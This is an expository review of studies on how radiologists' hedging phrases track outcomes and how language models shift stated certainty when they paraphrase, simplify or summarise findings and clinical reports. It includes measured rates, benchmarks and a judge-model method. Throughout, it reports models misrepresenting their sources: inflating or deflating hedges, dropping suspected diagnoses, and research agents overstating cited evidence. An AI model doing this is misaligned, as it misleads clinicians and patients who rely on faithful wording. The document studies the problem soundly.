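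ECE = E[ |E(*Y* | *S*) − *S*| ].

To estimate it, researchers usually sort the reports into bins of similar stated probability and compute

ECE ≈ Σ *p*ₘ |*r*ₘ − *g*ₘ|,

where *p*ₘ is the share of reports in bin *m*, *r*ₘ is the share of its patients who have the disease, and *g*ₘ is the average stated probability. Suppose a radiologist gives 100 patients a 30% chance of pneumonia and another 100 an 80% chance, and 40 of the first group and 70 of the second have it. Each bin holds half the reports and is off by 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.10.

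The radiologist in this example is underconfident in the first group, where the disease is more common than stated, and overconfident in the second. The ECE does not distinguish these errors, because it ignores the direction of each gap. Researchers therefore also draw a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of disease against the stated probability. Points above the diagonal mean the disease was more common than the radiologist stated, and points below it mean the disease was less common.

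A phrase with a curve has no single stated probability, so Wang and colleagues divide each report among the bins. With five equal bins, a "maybe" report modeled as Beta(2, 2) would contribute about 10% of its weight to the lowest bin, 25% to the next, 30% to the middle one, and then 25% and 10%. The frequency of disease in a bin becomes a weighted average,

*r*ₘ = Σ *w*ₙₘ*y*ₙ / Σ *w*ₙₘ,

where *w*ₙₘ is the weight of report *n* in bin *m*, *y*ₙ records whether that patient had the disease, and both sums run over all the reports. The other two quantities use the same weights. If every curve shrinks to a single point, the formulas turn back into the usual ones. The team used 100 bins, which would leave many of them empty or nearly so under the older method.

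### Chest X-rays checked against CT

The team applied this to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, dated January to September 2023. Each patient had both examinations within 12 hours of each other. The team treated the X-ray report as the radiologist's prediction and the CT report as the answer, since CT shows the chest in three dimensions and in more detail.

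A small language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted each disease and its certainty phrase from the reports. On about 150 reports that the researchers had labeled by hand, it was 97% accurate overall for X-ray reports and 91% for CT reports. CT reports also contain hedges, so the team counted some patients as partly positive, using the share of the CT phrase's curve that lies above 50%. With the poster's curve, a "likely" on CT would count as about 94% of a case.

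Radiologists were generally underconfident when they used weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used strong ones such as "likely". They also tended to be underconfident about atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), which is common, and overconfident about infection, which is harder to identify on an X-ray. Individual radiologists, identified by pseudonyms, also differed. "Bo" often wrote "may", and "Christen" often wrote "likely". "Avinash" had a reliability curve much like Bo's but was less well calibrated overall, which can happen when a radiologist uses the worst-calibrated phrases more often.

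Some of the general pattern may come from the method. For example, a radiologist might only ever write "maybe", and half her patients might have the disease. That is a reasonable use of the word, but if "maybe" is modeled as Beta(2, 2), her reports are spread over the whole scale, and half the patients in every bin have the disease. She will seem underconfident near 10% and overconfident near 90%, with an ECE of about 0.19. Adding a second phrase doesn't fix this. If she writes "likely", modeled as Beta(4, 1), in half of her reports, and 80% of those patients have the disease, then about 76% of patients in the top fifth of the scale will have it, against a stated probability of about 90%. The differences between diseases and between readers are harder to explain this way, because the team used the same curves for all of them.

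The patients were also unusual, since most people who have a chest X-ray do not have a CT within 12 hours. Those who do are probably sicker or harder to diagnose. Radiologists might be better calibrated on routine cases.

Makhnevich, Sinvani and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Chest Radiograph Impressions for Diagnosing Pneumonia*, reviewed 2,411 hospital visits in which the patient had both a chest X-ray and a CT within 48 hours of arriving at the emergency department. The X-ray impressions were negative for pneumonia in 61% of visits, uncertain in 32% and positive in 7%. The researchers sorted the uncertain impressions into four grades by their wording, using rules set in advance, and compared each grade with the CT results.

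The weakest grade did not differ significantly from the negative reports, nor the strongest from the positive ones, but every other comparison with the negative or positive reports showed a clear difference. This is good evidence that the strength of a hedge carries information about the patient. It doesn't prove that the weakest hedges are equivalent to "no pneumonia", because that comparison had a *P* value of 0.030 and missed significance only under the strict threshold (0.0033) the team set to allow for its many comparisons. CT is the better test, but its reports were also uncertain in 22% of visits.

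Hedges can rank patients correctly and still be badly calibrated. In *Value of a standardized lexicon for reporting levels of diagnostic certainty* (2014), Wibmer, Vargas and colleagues studied how radiologists reported whether prostate cancer had grown through the capsule of the gland. Before their hospital introduced a five-step lexicon, the radiologists used 38 different terms for their certainty in reports on 254 patients. Afterward, they used the lexicon's terms in 85.3% of cases. Checked against the removed prostates, the lexicon had an AUC of 0.852. Roughly, if one patient's cancer had grown through the capsule and another's had not, the first patient's report used the stronger term about 85% of the time, counting ties as half. A rewrite that strengthened every phrase while preserving their order would leave the AUC unchanged but could make calibration much worse.

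### Advising radiologists to swap phrases

Wang and colleagues calculate which phrases a badly calibrated radiologist should replace, and with which others. The usual way to correct a forecaster is to adjust the numbers, for example by converting every 80% to 70%, but that gives a radiologist little idea of what to write.

For each possible swap, from phrase *k* to phrase *l*, they compute a cost:

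*C*ₖₗ = (ECE after the swap − ECE before it) / *a*ₖ,

where *a*ₖ is the share of statements that use phrase *k*. A negative cost means that the swap improves calibration. An optimization method called optimal transport then finds the cheapest overall set of swaps, with a penalty for changing the mix of phrases too much. The result is a map that can recommend partial changes, such as using "maybe" in place of 30% of the radiologist's "likely" statements.

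For edema (fluid in the lungs), the map recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". For atelectasis, it recommended replacing "absent" with "may". A figure caption has "present" instead of "absent", but that looks like a slip, since replacing "present" with "may" would make an underconfident radiologist sound even less sure. Following the maps reduced the calibration error on the half of the reports that the team set aside for testing.

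Both recommendations add hedges, and both depend on how often this group of radiologists was right about this disease when they used this phrase. A model rewriting a single report does not have that data. Even with the data, the map weakens 30% of the "likely" statements at random, because it has no information about which ones should be weakened. The penalty on changing the mix of phrases also matters, because a radiologist who wrote "maybe" in every report might have a small calibration error if about half the patients were ill, but nobody could use her reports to decide whom to treat. The team warns against turning every "present" into "maybe" for this reason. It has not yet tested whether radiologists would accept such advice or could follow it while dictating.

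### Appendicitis after negative, indeterminate and positive reports

Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues give simpler figures from 983 CT reports on suspected appendicitis in Bangkok. They compared their three categories of report with the final diagnosis, which was based on surgery and pathology or, for patients who had no operation, on the clinical record. The table also gives the figures after two radiologists reread the indeterminate reports.

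| Category | Original reports | With appendicitis | Reports after rereading | With appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 479 | 4 (0.8%) | 512 | 5 (1.0%) |
| Indeterminate | 152 | 54 (35.5%) | 119 | 53 (44.5%) |
| Positive | 352 | 335 (95.2%) | 352 | 335 (95.2%) |

The original categories matched the outcomes well, with all three rates falling inside the researchers' limits of 10% and 90%. The middle rate is also close to one from another hospital in the same city. *Appendiceal wall thickness and Alvarado score are predictive of acute appendicitis* (Krisem, Jenjitranant and colleagues, 2023) reports appendicitis in 31 of 103 patients (30.1%) whose CT reports carried an "equivocal" score. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because 27 of the other 72 patients received antibiotics, which can cure mild appendicitis before anyone confirms it.

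The study puts some near-synonyms in different categories, such as "probable" (indeterminate) and "likely" (positive). A model that paraphrases "probable appendicitis" as "likely appendicitis" therefore moves the report from a group in which about one patient in three had the disease to one in which 19 in 20 did. The study does not give a rate for each phrase, so the rate among "probable" cases may have been well above the average for their group. But the paraphrase would still mislead surgeons who had learned from experience that "likely" nearly always means appendicitis at this hospital.

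Removing the hedges would make positive reports less accurate. If a model rewrote all 152 indeterminate reports as positive, there would be 504 positive reports, of which 389 (335 + 54) would be right, or 77%. The number of patients wrongly reported to have appendicitis would rise from 17 to 115. A real model would probably change only some of the indeterminate reports. If it rewrote a random fifth of them as positive, about 346 of 382 positive reports would be right, or 91%, and a surgeon might not notice the loss of accuracy for a long time.

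The full rewrite would look like an improvement to someone who measured only the share of appendicitis patients with a positive report, which would rise from 85.2% to 99.0%.

The harm from deflation would be even easier to overlook. If the model rewrote all 152 reports as negative, 58 of 631 negative reports (9.2%) would be wrong. That is still under the category's 10% limit, but a patient with a negative report would be about 11 times as likely to have appendicitis as before the rewriting.

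### When removing a hedge makes a report better

The same study gives a reason not to preserve every hedge. Of the 33 reports that the rereaders moved from indeterminate to negative, 32 were for patients who did not have appendicitis. If we count negative reports as predictions of no appendicitis and all others as predictions of appendicitis, the rereading raised accuracy from 87.9% to 91.0%. A language model that could do the same from the text alone would make some reports clearer and more accurate.

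The benefit to patients is less certain. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues suggest that vague wording may have led to unnecessary operations, since 61.3% of patients with indeterminate reports had surgery for presumed appendicitis, compared with 3.1% of those with negative reports. But these percentages use the categories assigned after rereading, so the 61.3% covers only the 119 patients whose reports the rereaders still found indeterminate. The 33 patients whose reports were reclassified are among the 512 in the negative group. Only 16 of those 512 had surgery, so at most 16 of the 33 did, and probably far fewer.

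The rereaders took "cannot be excluded" in one report to mean a normal appendix. Deleting the hedge but keeping the diagnosis would have produced "appendicitis", the opposite conclusion. The same edit would have been wrong for 32 of the 33 reports. To remove these hedges correctly, a model would have to identify the doubt as slight and rewrite the statement as a negative one.

Stating either conclusion confidently in the other 119 reports would have been unsafe, because 53 of the patients had appendicitis and 66 did not. The doubt came from visible findings that fell between those of the negative and positive groups. The median appendix diameter was 8 mm, compared with 6 mm in the negative group and 12 mm in the positive group, and 62% of the reports described inflamed-looking fat around the appendix, compared with 0.2% of negative reports and 91% of positive ones.

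A model might ignore the radiologist's phrase and infer the right level of certainty from findings like these. The Bangkok team tested a simple version of this idea, using fixed rules that combined the diameter of the appendix with three signs of inflammation. The rules put 27.9% or 46.1% of patients in the "possible" and "probable" categories, depending on the diameter used as the threshold for suspecting appendicitis, while the original reports put 15.5% in the indeterminate category. Positive results from the rules were correct about 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the original reports. The radiologists had looked at the whole scan, and their choice of phrase conveyed some of what the list of findings left out.

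## How often models change the certainty of a sentence they paraphrase

Belem and colleagues measured how often a language model changes the certainty expressed in a single sentence when rewriting it. They used both scientific findings and chest X-ray reports, so their results help show whether the problem is limited to medical language.

### From a certainty difference to a distortion rate

For each rewrite, the team estimates δ, the certainty of the rewrite minus that of the source. The distortion rate of a set of *N* rewrites is the share in which this difference is not zero:

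CD = (1/*N*) Σ 1[δₙ ≠ 0],

where 1[δₙ ≠ 0] equals 1 if rewrite *n* changed the certainty and 0 if it did not. Counting only the positive differences gives the inflation rate, and counting only the negative ones gives the deflation rate. If a model makes 20 of 100 sentences sound surer and 10 sound less sure, its distortion rate is 30%, and it inflates twice as often as it deflates. Averaging δ instead would let the two kinds of change partly cancel out. The drawback of counting is that a barely noticeable shift weighs as much as a change from "may" to "is".

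The team tried to estimate δ by scoring each text separately and subtracting, but this missed most increases in certainty, both with older classifiers and with a small language model. One classifier gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" a conclusion, which left little room to score a more certain version higher. It gave 0.999 to a version in which the findings "strongly support" the conclusion.

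The team therefore has a model judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly. The judge receives the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which is which. It first writes out what makes each text sound certain or uncertain, then picks one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B. Because such judges can favor a text for its position, the team runs every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If both runs pick the same text but differ on how strongly, the weaker answer counts. If they pick different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

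Opposite answers occurred in 7.3% to 12.6% of the paraphrased scientific findings, depending on which model wrote the paraphrase, and in up to 18.1% of findings rewritten as news. The team gave these pairs to a stronger model, GPT-5.1, which rated half of them as ties, gave opposite answers on another third, and found a clear direction in only about one in six. Treating the pairs as ties therefore probably hides few real shifts.

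In a controlled test of the judge, the team had other models edit scientific findings to sound surer, less sure or equally sure, and took 100 pairs of each kind. An early version of the judge, which chose among three answers instead of five, recognized 99 of the 100 weakened findings and 91 of the strengthened ones. It did less well on the pairs that were supposed to match: it called 62 of them ties, gave contradictory answers on 25 and found a difference in the other 13.

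Some of those 13 differences may have been real, since three of the researchers also agreed poorly on which matching pairs truly matched (kappa about 0.22). But the result suggests that the judge could report a distortion rate of around 10% even for careful paraphrases. It rated the edited version more certain in nine of the 13 cases and less certain in four. That is too few cases to establish a tendency, but a judge biased towards rating rewrites as more certain would make rewriting appear to inflate certainty.

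### Checking the judge against people

The team asked people to compare 240 of the pairs, all from the scientific tasks. It recruited 138 adults in the United States with at least an undergraduate degree and excluded nine who failed quality checks. The remaining 129 each compared 20 pairs on the same five-point scale, giving about 11 ratings per pair.

They agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, even though they had passed a screening test that required them to pick the majority's answer in at least four of five practice examples. Agreement was similar, at 0.217, among radiologists choosing phrases to match levels of certainty.

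When individuals disagree this much, the best available standard is their average. The team compared each person's answers with the average of everyone else's, using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. This takes two items at a time and checks whether both sets of ratings put them in the same order. If there are no ties,

τ = share of comparisons in the same order − share in the opposite order.

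The average person's correlation with the consensus was 0.34, and the judge's was 0.47. If there were no ties, this would mean that the average person ordered about 67% of comparisons as the group did, and the judge about 74%. The best of the older classifiers scored 0.16 lower than the judge.

The judge therefore matches the average reader better than a typical single reader would. It is good enough for comparing models over hundreds of sentences, but much less reliable for any one sentence, because it differs from the consensus on a quarter of comparisons.

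A bigger gap is that the study's participants compared no radiology sentences and were not chosen for medical knowledge. The judge's answers on radiology reports could therefore differ from those of radiologists, referring doctors or patients, who already interpret phrases such as "suspicious for" differently from one another.

Some of the judge's ratings look wrong. One source sentence said that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and the rewrite said it was difficult to determine whether there was fluid. The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, although both versions leave the question open. In another pair, lung markings that "could represent" one of two conditions became "suggestive of" one or the other. The judge rated that rewrite as slightly less certain, but most readers would probably find it more certain. Belem and colleagues present these pairs as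 cases in which the judge and an older classifier disagreed, so they are harder than average.

### Rates for five models on four tasks

The scientific material consists of 397 one-sentence findings from published papers in fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. The models either paraphrased each finding or rewrote it as a journalist at *The New York Times* would. The medical material consists of 800 sentences from 433 chest X-ray reports in the MIMIC-CXR collection. The models either paraphrased these sentences or put them into simpler language.

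The choice of medical sentences affects how well the results apply to ordinary reports. An automatic classifier picked 400 sentences that sounded certain and 400 that sounded uncertain, whereas real findings sections are mostly firm descriptions. An average report would therefore contain fewer hedges for a model to change. But all 800 sentences came from findings sections, so the study did not test impressions, where a changed hedge could do the most harm.

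The team ran the models between March and May 2026. Three were small commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other two, Qwen3 (8B) and Llama 3.3 (70B), are open models that anyone can download. The prompts were short, like those an ordinary user might write. Explicit instructions to preserve certainty only partly lowered the rates for scientific sentences.

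| Model | Scientific finding, paraphrased | Scientific finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

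Every model changed certainty more often in scientific findings than in X-ray sentences, and more often when writing news than when paraphrasing. The news versions differed most in their verbs. In one source sentence, studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can be used to regrow tissue at an amputation wound. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence", but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Scientists have discovered". A request for news invites this kind of change, since human journalists make it too. They did so less often than the models, however, in the news texts that the team checked with the same judge. The paraphrasing rates are better evidence of what happens when a user wants only new wording.

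For four of the five models, certainty changed less often in simplified X-ray sentences than in paraphrased ones. This is surprising, because a plain-language version has to replace hedges that are jargon. The difference may be due to the prompts, since only the simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation. The results therefore do not show that simplifying a report is safer than paraphrasing it.

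Most of the changes were small. When the team counted only the news rewrites that the judge had called clearly different from the originals, the rates fell from 44.3%–75.3% to 4.3%–15.6%. The 75% figure therefore means that the judge could tell the two versions apart in three-quarters of cases, not that three-quarters of the rewrites would mislead a reader. Whether a slight shift matters depends on the use. A newspaper reader may lose little when "we show" becomes "our findings demonstrate", but a surgeon might act on a slight change in how a possible appendicitis is described.

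The rates also depend on the judge. When the team repeated the measurement with the best of the older classifiers, they were lower on every task:

| Task | Range for the five models, GPT-5.4 mini as judge | Range for the five models, older classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific finding, paraphrased | 37.5%–64.0% | 24.7%–36.0% |
| Scientific finding, as news | 44.3%–75.3% | 28.7%–41.8% |
| X-ray sentence, paraphrased | 24.3%–38.3% | 6.0%–13.0% |
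| X-ray sentence, simplified | 12.5%–26.8% | 3.1%–6.4% |

The classifier probably misses real changes because it detects inflation poorly, while the judge probably counts some changes that few readers would notice. The true rate for radiology could lie anywhere between the two columns. Both methods show more frequent changes for science than for radiology, and for news than for paraphrase, so those comparisons are more reliable than any single percentage.

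All the models' rewrites scored high on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, so the changes in certainty were also not simply changes of subject. The news versions changed certainty more often than the paraphrases did, but scored no lower on similarity.

### Inflation and deflation

Three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The other two, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3, raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often. Llama also lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

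The exception for Llama may not be real. According to the older classifier, Llama inflated 21.7% of the scientific paraphrases and deflated 11.6%, and inflated 11.8% of the X-ray paraphrases and deflated 1.2%. The X-ray result is not independent evidence, because the team had used the same classifier to select those sentences. Still, GPT-5.4 mini may have rated Llama's paraphrases as less certain than other readers would, because of something in Llama's style. Both methods show a balance between inflation and deflation for GPT-5.4 nano on scientific text.

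The direction of a change also depends on how certain the source was, since a sentence that is already firm has little room to become firmer. To examine this, the team ranked the source sentences by how sure they sounded. The judge compared many pairs of source sentences, and a statistical model (a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank chess players from their games) turned its answers into a strength λ for each sentence. The probability that sentence *i* sounds surer than sentence *j* is

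*P*(*i* surer than *j*) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + θ√(λᵢλⱼ)),

where θ is at least 1 and allows for ties. For example, if two sentences have strengths of 4 and 1 and θ is 1.5, the first will sound surer 57% of the time and the second 25% of the time, and the rest will be ties. A sentence about where a catheter ends came out near the top of the radiology ranking, with a strength of 8.0. Near the bottom, at 0.00044, was "This could potentially be projectional", meaning that a shadow may be an effect of the angle of the X-ray.

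The team then compared the most hedged quarter of the sentences with the firmest quarter. In science, every model except Llama made 50% to 75% of the hedged findings sound more certain, but made only 10% to 35% of the firm ones sound less certain. In radiology, every model except Llama raised the certainty of 25% to 30% of the hedged sentences and lowered it for fewer than 16% of the firm ones.

Belem and colleagues argue that, because the two groups are the same size, a lack of room at the ends of the scale cannot explain this difference. But groups of the same size can have very different amounts of room to move. Judging by the radiology examples they print, a typical firm sentence is about six times as strong as a typical middling one, while a typical hedged sentence is more than 2,000 times weaker than the middling one. A model that drifted toward average wording, with no preference for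 certainty, would then inflate hedged sentences more often than it deflated firm ones.

Drift toward the average cannot explain all of these changes, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also added certainty to about 20% of the scientific findings that were already among the most firmly stated. In one case, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves". The explanation makes little practical difference to someone who depends on hedges, because the sentences that expressed the most doubt were the most likely to lose some of it.

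### Five paraphrases in a row

A text may go through several rewrites before it reaches its last reader. For example, a doctor might use a model to shorten a report for a referral letter, and the patient might then ask another model to explain the letter. The team simulated a simple version of this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and comparing every version with the original.

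In science, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, and the rates barely changed after that. In radiology, the inflation rate kept growing, by 13 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had inflated the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Deflation stayed roughly flat, below 15% for every model except Llama.

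The hedge often weakened gradually. For example, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became infiltrates that "are suggested by" the image, and then infiltration that "is evidenced by" it. Someone who compared each version only with the one before it might accept every change. Sentences whose wording had become more certain than the source rarely changed back, while those that had become less certain were more likely to later become more certain than the source.

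Each later paraphrase inflated the certainty of fewer sentences than the first. If every round had inflated 20% of the sentences that were still intact, 67% would have been inflated after five rounds. The actual rise from 20% to 40% over the last four rounds means that each inflated a net 7% or so of the intact sentences. The experiment may understate the problem for real documents, because it used the same model and prompt each time. A chain that combines shortening, simplifying and translating would have more ways to remove a hedge.

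### Larger models

Small models are cheap and widely used, but better ones might change certainty less often. The team tested larger models from the three commercial families on the two tasks where the small models had done worst, news and X-ray paraphrasing. In the table, the deflation rates are the distortion rates minus the inflation rates.

| Model | News: all changes | Inflated | Deflated | X-ray paraphrase: all changes | Inflated | Deflated |
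|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% | 11.1% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% | 19.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% | 29.1% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% | 27.0% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
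| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% | 24.3% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Larger Claude and Gemini models changed the certainty of news sentences somewhat less often than smaller ones did, but larger GPT models did not. On X-ray sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty almost as often as the much smaller Haiku.

The direction of the changes in certainty varied more than their totals. GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of news sentences twice as often as it raised it, the reverse of the usual pattern. In the Claude family, nearly all of the improvement on news came from less inflation, while deflation hardly changed. On X-ray sentences, seven of the eight models inflated certainty more often than they deflated it, and GPT-5.4 did so nearly six times as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception. Language models therefore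 tend to inflate certainty, but they do not always do so.

GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rates, but it was also the judge. A model may rate its own style as neutral and so miss changes in its own rewrites. The older classifier, which is unrelated to GPT-5.4 mini, also ranked it lowest in the GPT family, at 3.9% on X-ray paraphrases compared with 7.2% for nano. The difference on news was small (27.2% compared with 28.7%), so self-preference may still explain part of the judge's result there.

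### Whole documents

People usually give a model more than one sentence, so the team repeated the experiment with longer texts. The models paraphrased 500 abstracts of academic papers from 2020 or summarized them in one sentence. They also paraphrased or simplified the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. All 800 reports contained at least one uncertain sentence.

A longer text makes the judge's task harder because a rewrite can merge, reorder or drop claims. The judge has to find a claim that appears in both texts before comparing how certain each version sounds. The judge does not score claims that appear only in the rewrite, so an invented finding does not count as a change in certainty.

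The models changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of claims in the abstracts and 2.0% to 5.0% of sentences in the X-ray reports. In the abstracts, they raised certainty about 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The paper gives a ratio of 12.3 for Llama, but its rates for that model work out to about 3.5. In the X-ray reports, the ratio of increases to decreases ranged from 0.9 for Llama to 4.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

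The low rates for X-ray reports are per sentence, and a findings section in this collection has about six sentences. If changes were independent, a rate of 2% to 5% per sentence would mean that 11% to 26% of the rewritten reports contained at least one change. Most of the sentences are also firm descriptions that leave little to change, so the rate for hedged sentences could be higher, but the study does not report it separately. The rates also exclude hedged findings that the model left out, although a patient or doctor would then lose the whole warning.

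The evidence for the document-level judge is also weaker. For X-ray reports, the team built 160 sentence pairs with a known difference in certainty, and the judge generally got the clear cases right. But they used the same pairs to improve the judge's instructions, and no independent group of people rated them. They did not build a comparable set for the abstracts. These results are reasonable early evidence that inflation is not limited to isolated sentences, but the rates could change a good deal with a better-tested judge.

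### Newer models

Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models on related tasks, though neither repeats the comparison of single sentences.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. The models included GPT-6-astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Another model listed the claims in each paragraph and recorded whether the rewrite had kept, strengthened, softened, retracted or dropped each one.

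None of the 12 models added doubts when asked only to polish the paragraph. In a closer test of six of them, polishing softened 3% to 11% of the claims. Three rounds of polishing made little difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the models that Liao and colleagues tested repeatedly. Models may change fewer hedges when polishing because they can keep the author's words instead of having to find new ones. But the study's main measures count added doubts and weakened claims, so they would not detect a paragraph that became more certain.

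When asked to revise a paragraph so that it would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 7.9%. The older GPT-4o softened 15% and retracted 0.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. The models retracted more claims when they first wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised it in response. After one such round, three recent GPT versions had retracted 11% to 25% of the claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

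Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students read the full papers and checked 58 claims from paragraphs that GPT-6-astra had revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Both agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims, and both judged 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. The warranted changes included all 20 made to claims that both students considered overstated or contradicted by the paper. An author who asks for this kind of revision invites the model to reconsider the claims, so the changes are not distortion in the same sense as a hedge lost in a paraphrase. But the contrast shows that the wording of a request can determine whether a model makes claims more or less certain.

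Newer models also overstate conclusions when they combine several sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A model judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and a score of 3 or more counted as a material overstatement.

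By that standard, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol overstated 23% to 32% of their conclusions, depending on the set of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 overstated 45% to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research 85% to 93%. These rates are not comparable with those for paraphrasing, because a report on many documents has no single author whose certainty it should preserve, and a conclusion can count as overstated for being too broad as well as too certain. A system can also overstate sources because it has barely read them, and Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

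## What happens to diagnostic doubt in clinical summaries and patient-friendly versions

A discharge summary or radiology report can mention a dozen diagnoses, some confirmed, some excluded and some only suspected. A model that condenses or simplifies the document can lose the doubt about a suspected diagnosis by dropping the hedge or by leaving out the diagnosis altogether. Du and colleagues built a benchmark that counts these two losses separately, both in summaries for the next clinician and in versions for patients.

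### Five levels of doubt

The benchmark has 1,200 documents. Most come from MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of 2.6 million clinical notes, and the rest from a public set of pathology reports. It includes 200 documents of each of six kinds: three sections of discharge summaries (the assessment, the account of the hospital stay and the discharge diagnosis), the findings and impressions of radiology reports, and full pathology reports. The team found 9,184 cue-target pairs, such as "possible" and "pneumonia", and sorted them into five levels based on the cue.

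| Level | What the writer conveys | Examples of cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | The patient does not have it | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probable present | More likely than not | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possible present | One reasonable possibility | "possible", "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | The available information cannot settle it | "unclear", "too small to characterize" | 467 |
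| Mentioned only as something to check | Neither present nor absent | "rule out", "?" | 706 |

The benchmark includes only diagnoses with a hedge or negation attached, so it has no level for a diagnosis that the doctor simply states. The levels rank statements by how strongly the writer commits to them, from strongest to weakest, rather than by how probable the disease is, so "no pneumonia" is next to "likely pneumonia".

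Du and colleagues found the pairs with fixed rules rather than a language model, to avoid testing models against labels that a similar model had produced. To check the rules, two members of the team with medical backgrounds reviewed 891 pairs from 90 documents. They judged 82% correct on average, with moderate agreement (kappa 0.61), so nearly one pair in five may have the wrong diagnosis or the wrong cue.

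The levels also group phrases that radiologists distinguish. "Cannot exclude" and "may represent" are both classed as "possible", so swapping them would count as faithful, although the radiologists surveyed by Lakhani and colleagues rated "may represent" much higher than "not excluded". "Consistent with" is classed only as "probable", but it is the strongest term in Memorial Sloan Kettering's lexicon, so deleting it may change the message less than the scoring implies. Du and colleagues put "suspicious for" under "probable" in their main table but under "possible" in their full list of cues.

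The documents express a wider range of doubt than ordinary notes do, because the team left out any with fewer than two levels of doubt and favored those with the most.

### How the scoring treats "possible pneumonia"

Suppose a note contains the phrase "right lower lobe opacity, possible pneumonia". A search pattern finds the cue "possible", which modifies the words after it, so the program takes those words as the candidate target. Medical-language software then recognizes "pneumonia" there and links it to a code in the Unified Medical Language System, a large dictionary that gives synonyms the same code. The program now has a pair, the cue and the diagnosis, at the "possible" level.

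After a model rewrites the note, the scoring program searches the new text for the word "pneumonia", a variant of it or another name with the same code. These invented rewrites show possible results.

| The rewrite contains | Score |
|---|---|
| No mention of pneumonia | Diagnosis lost |
| "This may be pneumonia" | Same level |
| "Pneumonia in the right lower lobe" | Flat assertion |
| "Likely pneumonia" | Partial shift toward certainty |
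| "It is unclear whether this is pneumonia" | Added hedging |

If *S* is the set of all pairs in the source and *S*₊ the pairs whose diagnosis also appears in the rewrite, the share of diagnoses kept is

|*S*₊| / |*S*|.

The four other scores are shares of *S*₊ alone, so a model that deleted most of the doubtful diagnoses but copied the rest word for word would have a nearly perfect score for keeping the level. That score has to be read together with how many doubtful diagnoses the model deleted.

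### Results with plain prompts

The team tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Each model wrote a brief handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. The plain prompts did not mention hedges, although the one for the patient version included an instruction not to change the meaning.

| Model | Version | Diagnoses kept | Of those: same level | Flat assertion | Partly more certain | More hedged |
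|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Handoff | 55.3% | 43.3% | 41.9% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Patient | 32.8% | 33.6% | 45.0% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Handoff | 50.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Patient | 46.5% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Handoff | 53.4% | 44.4% | 37.9% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
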